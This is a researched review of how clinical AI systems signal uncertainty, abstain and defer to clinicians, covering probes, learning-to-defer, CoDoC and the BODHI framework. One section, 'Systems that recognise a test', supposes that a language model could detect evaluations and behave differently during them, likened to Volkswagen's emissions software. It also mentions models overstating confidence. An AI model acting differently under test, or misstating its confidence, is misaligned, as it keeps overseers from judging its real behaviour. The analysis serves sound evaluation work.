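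Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared nine confidence signals from five models that answer questions about medical images. On one set of questions, SLAKE, the best and the worst signals were both internal probes. The probes' training on everyday photographs may have put them at a disadvantage.

| Study | Cases and model | Discrimination of stated confidence | Discrimination of token probabilities | Discrimination after extra training |
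|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Exam questions, GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | not tested |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Exam questions, Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | Emergency abdominal cases, Kimi K2.6 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Li and colleagues | Exam cases, Qwen with 27 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | SLAKE image questions, five models | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.54 to 0.70 (four probes) |

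The rows are not directly comparable because the studies asked for confidence in different ways and at different points. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that how confidence is measured can change which signal looks better, even for the same answers.

The wording of the prompt also affects how useful a model's stated confidence is. Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, tested the medical model MedGemma on images of bowel tissue. In the larger of two image sets, MedGemma gave the same confidence for 96% of images, and its confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers no better than chance (discrimination of 0.499). Gemma 3, the general model from which Google developed MedGemma, reached 0.698. MedGemma's token probabilities were not reliably better, but agreement between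 its answers to five versions of the prompt gave a useful signal, as did its stated confidence under one rewritten prompt. Both of these methods used only the model's outputs. Neither model was accurate enough for clinical use.

Probes also have difficulty with unfamiliar questions. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four fairly small models to tell correct answers to medical exam questions from incorrect ones. Discrimination was between 0.73 and 0.80 on similar questions. It fell by about 0.10 on average when the researchers changed the writing style and by only 0.03 when they changed the medical specialty. But on questions from an Indian medical entrance exam it fell by 0.21, leaving the probes only slightly better than chance. The probes also tended to reject correct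 statements that contained a negation. In the two larger models, simply asking the model whether the answer was correct and reading the probability it gave to "yes" worked about as well as a probe.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports an example from outside medicine. A small model said "yes" to all 1,200 logical conclusions it was given, although half were invalid. Its activations contained information missing from those answers, and a probe used it to distinguish valid from invalid conclusions with a discrimination of 0.96. But the model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no" achieved 0.89, and moving the threshold between them raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.008.

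Other studies also disagree about how much activations add:

- *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal that correlated with accuracy at 0.80 and was almost unrelated to the signal behind stated confidence.
- *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a probe on Gemma 3 predicted correctness no better than a calibrated confidence score (0.59 against 0.62).
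- In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and stated confidence ranked forecasts about equally well, but the probe's calibration error was 4.4%, against 9.3% for stated confidence.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that, in earlier work by Kumaran, a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. Stated confidence may therefore partly measure something other than the chance of being right. A system that used it to decide when to abstain could withhold right answers and commit to wrong ones.

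These studies are good evidence against relying on a chatbot's stated confidence without checking it. They are weaker evidence for requiring hospitals to look inside the model, because each of the medical studies exposed the problem by measuring discrimination from outside. A vendor can use a probe to produce a better uncertainty signal, and the hospital can judge that signal by its results. Access to more than the model's text still matters, because without it a hospital can't find out whether the token probabilities would have worked better.

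### Systems that recognise a test

In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. A clinical language model could also behave differently under test, even if nobody intended it. Multiple-choice exam questions look very different from messages from worried parents, and a model might ask for a child's weight when an exam question omits it but guess the dose when a parent's message does. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use well above chance, although recognising a test doesn't by itself show that a model behaves differently in one.

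This argument applies mainly to language models. A classifier that receives only a scan has little information to distinguish a test from routine use if the test scans come from the hospital's ordinary work. Advocates of behavioural testing would make language-model tests equally hard to recognise, for example by running the system silently on real messages before anyone acts on its answers. Critics reply that no test can fully reproduce real use, and that internal signals might show whether a model is treating a case as a test. Those signals would also need testing, since a probe that works on obvious exam questions might miss cases where the model responds to subtler cues.

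### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls for models whose own computation people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points score. She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and make the model unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model's predictions in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a user may not know which cases those are.

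Rudin also disputes the assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood results, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In her best-known example, a few rules based mainly on age and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. She suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version of her proposal would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable ones are.

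Ghassemi and colleagues share her distrust of explanations added after the fact, but recommend rigorously validating the opaque model instead. If an interpretable model performs equally well, a hospital loses no accuracy by choosing it, and its errors are easier to find, as with the weight on asthma in the pneumonia example. The two positions conflict only when the opaque model performs better, which is more likely with scans than with a table of blood results. No list of rules comes close to a language model at answering patients' free-text questions.

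### Evidence about behaviour, or a requirement in its own right

Examining a system's computation might be useful because it helps predict what the system will do. Or it might be something a hospital should require even if it doesn't improve on predictions made from tests.

The four arguments support the first claim to different degrees. A hospital that knows a network relies on chest drains knows which patients the network will fail. It learns much less from a probe that works on one exam and fails on another. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of language models working from corrupted information, warns that people who can read a model's internal state may still fail to predict its behaviour. People who would judge a system only by what it does can still accept internal evidence as a reason to run another test or to delay deployment until they have the results.

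The second claim needs a different justification, such as a patient's right to know the reasons for a decision or a doctor's ability to challenge it. When the opaque system is more accurate, acting on this claim also means accepting more errors. In the 1,000-scan example, the system answered 800 scans and misread 20. Suppose an interpretable system answered the same 800 and misread 28. Anyone who requires interpretability in its own right would have to explain why it justifies eight more misreadings.

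## The case for judging the clinician and the system together

If two systems each answer 800 of 1,000 scans, comparing them only on those answers leaves out the 200 scans that someone else still has to read. Some researchers therefore argue that a hospital should measure the errors that the clinician and the system make together. On this view, whether abstention helps depends partly on who takes over, so it cannot be judged from the system's outputs or internal computation alone.

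In the 1,000-scan example, the system misreads 20 of the 800 scans it answers. Suppose a clinician reads the other 200 and misreads 10% of them. That adds 20 errors, for a total of 40, half the 80 the system would have made by answering everything. But scans that are hard for the system may be hard for people too. If the clinician misreads 30% of them, the total is 20 + 60 = 80, the same as with no abstention, and the hospital has paid for 200 extra readings.

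| Who reads the 200 least confident scans | Errors on the other 800 | Errors on the 200 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| A clinician who misreads 10% of them | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A clinician who misreads 30% of them | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| A clinician who misreads 40% of them | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Selective risk is 2.5% whichever clinician reads the withheld scans, so it is the same for a hospital that halves its errors and one that gains nothing. The system would have misread 30% of the withheld scans, so passing them to a clinician reduces total errors only if the clinician misreads fewer than 30% of them. The clinician's error rate on these scans can't be inferred from their average over all scans.

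The hospital also needs to know how well the clinician would have read the other 800. If the clinician would have misread 1% of those and 10% of the hard ones, reading everything by hand would produce 8 + 20 = 28 errors, fewer than the 40 with the system's help. Using the system would therefore mean 12 more errors and 800 fewer readings for the clinician. That could be reasonable where patients wait months for a radiologist, but a hospital that looked only at selective risk would not know about the extra errors.

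### When to pass a case on

Let $\ell_S(x)$ be the expected loss, meaning the average harm, if the system answers case $x$. Let $\ell_C(x)$ be the expected loss if the clinician answers it, and $c(x)$ the cost of the clinician's time and the delay. The case costs $\ell_S(x)$ if the system answers and $\ell_C(x)+c(x)$ if it defers. As long as deferring one case doesn't affect the others, the hospital minimises its total expected loss by choosing the cheaper option for each patient. The system should therefore defer when

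$$\ell_S(x) > \ell_C(x)+c(x) .$$

If every error costs 1, then $\ell_S(x)=1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the system's answer is right, and $\ell_C(x)$ is the probability $e(x)$ that the clinician is wrong. The system should then defer when

$$p < 1-e(x)-c(x) .$$

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if the expert's time has no cost, the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the system to be right. Chow's rule has the same form, but uses a fixed cost $\alpha$ in place of $e(x)+c(x)$, the expert's chance of error plus the cost of the expert's time. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, show that using a fixed cost is equivalent to assuming that the person who takes over has the same loss on every case.

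The right threshold therefore depends on who receives the case. Suppose having a clinician read a scan costs 2% as much as a misreading. If the scan goes to a specialist who misreads 3% of such scans, the system should defer whenever its probability of being right is below 95%. If it goes to a junior doctor who misreads 30%, the system should defer only when that probability is below 68%. A vendor can't choose between these thresholds without knowing who works at the hospital.

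A system should also sometimes answer even when it is unsure. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and would normally pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's answer. A different doctor might be better than either, so when several clinicians are available, the system can compare $e(x)+c(x)$ for each and choose the clinician with the lowest total. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how later researchers extended the mathematics to several experts and to a population of experts.

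The rule also explains why the source of a system's doubt can matter. In the earlier example of two equally doubtful scans, deferring the one with mirrored organs greatly reduces expected harm if a specialist would misread it only 5% of the time. A second reading of the ambiguous shadow adds work without improving accuracy. That patient may still benefit from a doctor's advice, but a rule based only on right and wrong readings doesn't count that benefit.

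If clinicians don't have time for every case that qualifies, the hospital should send them the cases with the largest expected gain, $\ell_S(x)-\ell_C(x)-c(x)$, which may not be the cases where the system is least confident. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that when a system takes several steps, deferral is most valuable before the system commits to an action, because early errors may be irreversible. For example, a system that can send prescriptions should flag its uncertainty before a prescription reaches the pharmacy.

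### Missed disease and false alarms

So far every error has cost the same. Suppose instead that missing a disease costs $M$, a false alarm costs $F$, and deferral costs $d$, including the clinician's expected errors. If the probability of disease is $q$, answering "healthy" costs $qM$ on average, and answering "diseased" costs $(1-q)F$. Deferral is the cheapest option when $d$ is below both, that is, when

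$$\frac{d}{M} < q < 1-\frac{d}{F} .$$

If a missed tumour and a false alarm are equally bad ($M=F=1$) and deferring is a fifth as bad ($d=0.2$), the system should defer when the probability of disease is between 20% and 80%. If a missed tumour is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should still report a tumour above 80% but rule one out only below 1%. This example keeps $d$ fixed, but $d$ should rise with $M$ because clinicians miss tumours too.

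Gandouz, Holzmann and Heider (2021), in *Machine learning with asymmetric abstention for biomedical decision-making*, tested models that abstain when the predicted probability falls within a range that need not be centred on 50%. They fitted a simple statistical model to three public datasets of between 376 and 1,831 cases. For breast tumours, the best asymmetric range ran from about 26% to 46%, so the model would abstain at 40% but answer at 50%. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the model scored 0.925 without abstention, 0.951 with a symmetric range and 0.980 with the asymmetric one. For prostate cancer, the model scored slightly lower with the asymmetric range than with the symmetric one (0.540 against 0.556), but it abstained on fewer cases.

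These gains may be too optimistic, because Gandouz and colleagues chose the ranges on the same cases they used to measure the results. They also chose the range with the highest product of the accuracy score and the share of cases answered, which doesn't require anyone to decide how many false alarms a missed cancer is worth. A hospital that applied the cost-based rule would have to make that decision, because the rule starts from the harm that each error does.

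### How a system learns to defer

To use the deferral rule, developers need an estimate of how likely the clinician is to be wrong on each kind of case. Madras and colleagues proposed that a system should learn this from past decisions, an approach they call learning to defer. The version that Mozannar and Sontag developed works as follows:

1. Developers collect past cases. For each one they need the data that the system will see, the true diagnosis, and the clinician's own diagnosis.
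2. They add one more option, "defer", to the diagnoses that a classifier can choose. The classifier gives each option a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Training rewards the classifier for giving a high probability to the true diagnosis. If the clinician got the case right, training also rewards it for giving a high probability to "defer".
4. With a new patient, the system chooses the option with the highest probability. If that is "defer", the case goes to the clinician.

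For a case with true diagnosis $y$ and clinician's diagnosis $m$, training minimises

$$-\ln p_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\ln p_{\text{defer}} .$$

Suppose 80% of patients with a certain kind of scan have a tumour, and the clinician reads 90% of such scans correctly. With enough data, the classifier's probabilities for "tumour", "no tumour" and "defer" become proportional to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. Dividing each number by their sum, 1.9, gives 42%, 11% and 47%, so the system defers. If the clinician were right on only 70% of such scans, "tumour" would have the highest probability and the system would answer.

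Developers need the clinician's diagnoses to calculate the second term. They also need the true diagnoses from another source, such as biopsies. If a hospital treated its radiologists' reports as the truth, the radiologists would appear never to be wrong, and the system would learn to defer almost every case to them.

Hospitals may have such records for only some of their cases. Mozannar and Sontag tested a solution on everyday photographs, using people's labels for a small part of the collection. They trained a second model to predict when people would be wrong and used its predictions for the photographs without labels. The combined accuracy of people and classifier was 96.3%, compared with 95.1% when the researchers trained the classifier separately and compared its confidence with an estimate of people's accuracy. But the more accurate method passed 48% of the photographs to people, compared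 with 21% for the other.

Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also helps when the classifier is simple or the data are scarce, because the classifier can focus on cases the clinician gets wrong and neglect those it will defer. Madras and colleagues used health records and a simulated decision-maker to test whether a system would adapt in this way. When they reversed 30% of the decision-maker's decisions about men, the system learned to defer more of the women's cases and fewer of the men's.

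Testing a clinician and a system separately can be a poor guide to how they perform together. Mozannar and Sontag combined a classifier for offensive tweets with a simulated expert, and compared false-alarm rates on tweets in African-American English with those on other tweets. The rates differed by 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 for the expert alone. When the system deferred to the expert whenever the expert seemed more reliable than the classifier, they differed by 45 points, which separate audits of the classifier and the expert would have missed.

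### Whether a simple threshold does as well

Deferring whenever uncertainty passes a threshold requires no records of clinicians' decisions. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared five such methods with two that learn when to defer. It used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. It measured accuracy on the images each system did not defer, giving equal weight to eyes with and without glaucoma.

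Three of the threshold methods, including one that used only an ordinary classifier's output probability, became more accurate as they deferred more images. The two learned methods improved at first, but one became less accurate after deferring about 15% of images and the other after about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mainly images with glaucoma, whether or not it could classify them. The threshold methods also generally did better on blurred and noisy images. But they were not reliably better, because one became less accurate the more it deferred.

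The comparison is less damaging to learned deferral than it seems, because neither learned method used any clinician's decisions. Both were trained with a fixed penalty for deferring, which makes them closer to Chow's rule than to a system that adapts to a particular doctor. Nobody read the withheld images either, so the study can't show which approach would have led to fewer errors in total. Deferring most of the glaucoma images might be sensible, since that classifier detected only 44% of glaucoma cases and an ophthalmologist might do much better. Wundram and Baumgartner's results are a good reason for a hospital without records of its clinicians' decisions to prefer a threshold, but they don't show whether learned deferral would have the advantage with such records.

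Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, do count what happens to withheld cases. In 2024 they proposed plotting the joint risk at every level of coverage:

$$\text{joint risk}=\text{coverage}\times\text{selective risk}+(1-\text{coverage})\times\text{clinician's error rate on withheld cases} .$$

In the 1,000-scan example, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 4%, or 40 errors. The researchers applied the idea to ovarian tumours in ultrasound images from 3,652 patients in eight countries. About 14 of the 66 doctors had assessed each examination, and laboratory analysis of tissue supplied the true diagnosis.

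Doctors made more mistakes on the cases where the models were uncertain, so the worry about hard scans is realistic. But the models' accuracy fell further, and below a certain confidence the doctors did better. Referring the cases below that level to doctors reduced total errors, while referring more increased them. Selective risk alone would have been misleading, because it tends to keep falling as the system withholds more answers, so withholding nearly everything looks best. For patients scanned with unfamiliar ultrasound machines, doctors and models together scored about 4% higher than either alone and used 75% less of the doctors' time.

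Konuk and colleagues also argue that standard measures can favour the wrong uncertainty method. One recalibrated network looked mediocre on most of those measures but did best alongside doctors. The evidence is thin, because the main test set had only 278 patients, the seven methods had nearly the same summary scores (0.388 to 0.394), and the peak results use whichever coverage turned out best for each method.

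### CoDoC

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google and other institutions tested deferral on a much larger scale with a system called CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow). They designed it to work with a diagnostic model that a hospital already has and can't modify. They described the work in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in 2023.

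CoDoC learns from past cases for which developers have the model's confidence score, the true diagnosis and the clinicians' decision. From these it estimates how often the clinicians and the model are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. It smooths the estimates because there may be few patients with the disease. Developers choose how to weigh finding disease against avoiding false alarms, and CoDoC then defers to clinicians at the scores where they do better under that weighting. It uses only the score, so it treats two patients with the same score alike, even if one has a kind of tumour that doctors often miss.

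The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In British screening, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements.

| Arrangement | Cancers detected (sensitivity) | Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
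| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to two readers, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Compared with ordinary double reading, the setting that finds more cancers would have detected about 14 more and caused about 250 more false alarms. The other setting would have detected about three more cancers and caused about 200 fewer false alarms. The choice between them depends on whether finding 11 more cancers justifies about 460 more false alarms, or roughly 40 for each cancer. The study's summary reports 25% fewer false alarms and 66% less work for clinicians, but the percentages in the table imply closer to 21% fewer false alarms.

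In a smaller American test, specificity rose from 84.5% to 90.9% and sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, but only about 30 examinations in the test set showed cancer. CoDoC's smoothing helped in that test, but when the researchers had many past cases to learn from, simply searching for the best thresholds gave almost identical results.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using data from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka. It raised specificity for three of them by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but didn't help the two most accurate. Even when the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by letting it learn directly from the test cases, they found almost no room for improvement. For those two systems, the radiologists had too little to add at any level of confidence, so deferring to them would have taken time without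 reducing errors.

All of these results are retrospective. The clinicians had read the images earlier, in their ordinary work or a previous study, and the researchers worked out what would have happened if CoDoC had chosen between their decisions and the model's. This assumes that a radiologist who receives only the hard cases reads them as well as when they are mixed with easy ones. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as "hypothetical", and Dvijotham and colleagues called for prospective studies. Screening programmes and reader experiments have since begun to test the assumption with working clinicians.

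*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. It compared two models that were almost equally accurate at auditing patient records (72.8% and 72.5%), but to reach the same target, one needed human review of 39% of cases and the other 30%.

### What joint measurement demands

Defenders of a behavioural standard can reply that they already accept this view, since their standard covers the consequences of a system's outputs, including a clinician's misreading of a deferred scan. The reply is fair, but it means a vendor can't show on its own that a system meets the standard. A vendor can measure selective risk and coverage before a hospital buys the system, but measuring the joint error rate requires that hospital's clinicians, and the rate may change when the staff changes.

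A system may not need to learn about every reader individually. In the British data, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose decisions it had not learned from. On average, sensitivity rose by 5.4 percentage points and specificity by 0.9. These readers all worked in the same national programme, though, so the result may not extend to doctors with different training.

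After deployment, the hospital no longer finds out what the clinician would have said about the cases the system answers. If a dermatologist was poor at spotting melanomas without pigment, and the system therefore stopped sending them to her, she would lose the chance to improve by reading them, and the hospital could not tell if she improved anyway. The hospital could send her a random sample of the cases the system would otherwise answer, and count the extra readings as part of the workload of deferral.

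## The case for designing humility as a way of conducting a consultation

A deferral rule determines who should answer a case. A good doctor who is unsure does more than hand the patient over. She explains what puzzles her, asks about things the patient hasn't mentioned, and suggests who might know. Some researchers want clinical AI systems to behave similarly. They regard withholding an answer as the smallest part of what they call epistemic humility, and would judge a system by how it conducts the whole consultation.

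### What humility asks of a person and of a machine

In *Computer Says*, an editorial in a bioethics journal, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma define epistemic humility as a disposition to acknowledge the limits of one's knowledge and a willingness to share those limits with others. They add that it doesn't mean downplaying one's expertise without good reason. A dermatologist who recognises an ordinary wart but tells the patient it could be anything is not being humble, because she knows what it is.

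Researchers who study humility in people often use questionnaires. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) describes one in which people rated nine statements about their own health beliefs on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for being open to new information was 4.63. When nearly everyone rates themselves near the top of the scale, the answers do little to distinguish humble people from stubborn ones. Watching what a person does when a colleague disagrees is more informative.

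The same approach works for a machine, since it doesn't require settling whether the machine has inner states. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes humility in AI systems as the capacity to recognise limitations, quantify uncertainty and defer appropriately to human experts. It pairs humility with curiosity, meaning seeking information that would reduce the uncertainty. The paper opens with an imagined system called HECTOR, which reads a 78-year-old's chest X-ray and reports a 72% probability of fluid in the lungs, plus or minus 11 points. When the doctor disagrees and asks what the system is unsure about, HECTOR highlights a patch in the lower left lung and reports that its training data came mostly from younger patients.

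Because HECTOR did not abstain, its reading would count as one more accepted answer under coverage and selective risk, although the doctor has also learned where to look again and why the reading might be wrong. For the parent who asks about ibuprofen, humble conduct would include asking for the child's weight, explaining that the dose depends on it, and suggesting a pharmacist if there are no scales in the house. Guessing a dose and reporting lower confidence in it would not be an adequate substitute. *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2025) argues more generally that gaps in knowledge call for distinct responses and not merely adjusted confidence levels, though it tested its system on only twenty synthetic prompts.

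### How BODHI works

The most developed version of this view comes from Leo Anthony Celi, a physician and researcher at MIT, with Cajas Ordóñez and many others. They call it BODHI, but their two main papers expand the name differently. *Beyond overconfidence* uses it for Bridging, Open, Discerning, Humble, Inquiring, and describes a general design philosophy without testing it. *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Arslan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for Balanced, Open-minded, Diagnostic, Humble, and Inquisitive, and tests a specific method. Below, BODHI means the tested method.

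It consists of instructions to an existing language model, so nobody has to retrain the model. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI* describes two passes:

1. The model writes a structured assessment of its own position. It classifies the task, estimates its uncertainty, lists missing information, drafts one or two clarifying questions, and notes any warning signs that call for escalation.
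2. The model writes its reply to the clinician, using the first assessment as a guide.

Between the two, a grid called the Virtue Activation Matrix selects one of four stances based on the model's confidence and the complexity of the case. The names below come from *BODHI Framework*, a page by the research group itself, MIT Critical Data. The cases are hypothetical.

| Stance | Model's confidence | Complexity | A case that might fit |
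|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed and monitor | High | Low | A healthy adult has a cold. Give advice and explain when to come back. |
| Watchful and alternatives | High | High | A patient with several illnesses probably has pneumonia. Give the diagnosis and list others to rule out. |
| Clarify and review | Low | Low | A parent asks for an ibuprofen dose. Ask for the child's weight. |
| Escalate and reframe | Low | High | A patient on ten drugs has unexplained weakness. Recommend a specialist. |

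The framework also includes an Epistemic Virtue Score, which Janan Arslan and Kurt Benke developed at the University of Melbourne. MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* describes it as a check that the system's confidence properly reflects the uncertainty and complexity of each case. If confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system can flag the mismatch and request a particular test, more of the patient's history, or a specialist's opinion.

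*Beyond overconfidence* presents an earlier grid that plots complexity against stakes, meaning how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose a patient has textbook signs of a heart attack. The case is simple and a model would probably be confident, so the tested grid leads to "proceed and monitor" unless the first pass has picked up a warning sign. The earlier grid would send the case to a human because a mistake could kill the patient. Another advantage is that a hospital can list life-threatening conditions in advance, without relying on the model's confidence.

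### Better answers or more questions

Arslan and colleagues tested BODHI on 200 written cases from HealthBench Hard, the difficult part of a benchmark that OpenAI built with 262 doctors. They used two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and repeated the test with five random seeds, which gave 2,000 observations.

| Measure | GPT-4.1-mini alone | GPT-4.1-mini with BODHI | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4o-mini with BODHI |
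|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with clarifying questions | 7.8% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 73.5% |
| Overall quality score | 2.5% | 19.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

BODHI instructs the model to draft one or two questions for every case, so most of the very large rise in questions shows that the models followed the instruction. GPT-4o-mini shows more clearly than the other model that asking more questions need not make a model much more helpful. It went from never asking a question to asking one in almost three-quarters of its replies, but its overall quality hardly changed.

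GPT-4.1-mini's gain of 16.6 points is harder to dismiss. The overall score covers accuracy and completeness as well as communication, following instructions, and sensitivity to context, so some of the gain may come from better medical content. Some of it may also come from criteria that directly reward asking for context. The paper's abstract reports no rate of wrong diagnoses or harmful advice, which is the figure a hospital would most want. It does report very large effect sizes, and these are easy to misread. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

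$$d=\frac{\bar x_{\text{BODHI}}-\bar x_{\text{alone}}}{\text{standard deviation}} .$$

For GPT-4.1-mini's questions, $d$ was 16.38. Rates of 7.8% and 97.3% give a $d$ of only about 4 when it is calculated from individual replies. The published figure probably compares the averages of whole runs, which differ little because every run uses the same 200 cases. If so, it shows that the result is repeatable on those cases but provides little information about the benefit to a patient.

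A language model also grades the answers on this benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. That is reassuring for ordinary answers, but less so for answers from a model prompted to sound humble, because the grader might give credit for a cautious phrase whether or not the caution fits the patient.

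Scores for communication fell by about 12 points in both models, which counts against the suspicion that the grader simply rewarded humble wording. The researchers attribute the fall to caution, because hedged replies full of questions sound less polished, and suggest that the benchmark may penalise behaviour that makes AI safer. If they are right, the benchmark could also be wrong about cautious replies where scores rose. Alternatively, the replies may have been harder to use. Doctors could settle this by working with both versions, and Celi's team planned to introduce the framework to clinicians in the Beth Israel Lahey Health system.

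Other published results suggest that the gain depends heavily on the model and the cases. On the software's page, BODHI's developers claim a rise from 0.0% to 24.2% on HealthBench Hard, but only from 85.0% to 88.3% on a set of criteria that at least two physicians had validated, where there was less room to improve. OpenAI reported 31.6% on HealthBench Hard for its model o3 without any such prompting. That is well above GPT-4.1-mini with BODHI, although the comparison is rough because Arslan and colleagues used only 200 of the cases. A hospital might gain more from a better model than from instructing a weak one to be humbler, though it could try both.

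A deeper problem is that the model assesses itself. Language models tend to overstate their confidence, as Bentegeac and colleagues found with exam questions. If BODHI's first pass does the same, it will place difficult cases in the "proceed and monitor" box, and the second pass will produce a confident reply. The Epistemic Virtue Score can correct this only if its estimate of what the evidence supports is better than the model's. If the same model supplies both estimates, they may share the same error, and then no mismatch will appear.

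Listing missing information may be more robust to overconfidence, because a model that is far too sure of its diagnosis might still flag that nobody has recorded the child's weight. The first pass also leaves a written record, so a hospital can compare the stated uncertainty with the errors that follow and measure its discrimination as it would for any other signal. It would also be worth comparing BODHI with a one-line instruction to ask a question before answering, to test whether the matrix and the score add anything.

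### Whether software can be humble at all

Some critics think it is a mistake to call AI humble, because humility belongs to people, who can care about being wrong and have to live with the result. A program loses nothing if it wrongly defers a case. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports the view of two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that AI cannot take on the responsibilities of accepting risk and owning outcomes, however accurate it becomes.

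Chida (2026), in *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine*, makes a similar claim about curiosity. As a student, she concluded that a patient with abdominal pain and constipation had irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor asked the same questions she had, then noticed that the patient was looking at the floor and asked what was worrying her. The patient's sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer. A system that received only the typed symptoms would have had nothing to prompt that question. Developers could make it ask every patient about their worries, which might well help, but it still would not have noticed that this patient was looking at the floor.

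Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, treats virtues as motives that organisations can cultivate in the people who build the technology. He lists justice, honesty, responsibility and care, supported by prudence and fortitude. *Rule-Based Moral Principles* turned the same six virtues into rules for a program. The rules leave out part of what the virtues do, since fortitude helps a developer resist pressures that distort judgement, and a program applying a rule called "fortitude" feels no such pressure.

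Celi's group would accept part of this. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues also want developers to document what their systems can't do, and hospitals to refuse systems that lack adequate validation. The sceptic worries that a humble manner in the software could make these steps easier to skip. HECTOR's first message to the doctor includes the line "You might know something I don't." This is courteous, but it also gives the doctor the job of catching the error. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop* that relying on clinicians for oversight shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

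A humble manner might also lead doctors to trust the system more than they should. HECTOR ends by telling the doctor that it would love to learn. If the hospital's version is fixed until the next update, that statement is false, and it makes a program seem like a conscientious junior colleague. The danger is greatest when the system gives no warning. In the 1,000-scan example, 20 of the 80 misreadings are among the accepted answers. A radiologist who believes that the system always flags uncertainty would be least likely to check those 20.

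Training doctors to use AI may not be enough to keep its errors from misleading them. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult accurate suggestions throughout scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. The trial did not vary how humble the suggestions sounded, so it can't show whether humble wording helps or harms. Maximin Lange, who worked on BODHI, expects it to help. He told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that disagreeing with a fluent system takes considerable effort on a busy shift, so the system should make its uncertainty visible.

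The usual reply to the critics is that "humble" can describe only a pattern of conduct. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) deliberately leaves consciousness aside and treats each virtue as a quantity with a best value between two extremes. For a clinical system, the extremes would be answering everything confidently and constantly abstaining when it should answer. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues describe rats as humble because they seek more information when a decision is uncertain. The comparison shows that the researchers use the word in a minimal sense, though it doesn't show that humility would improve medical software.

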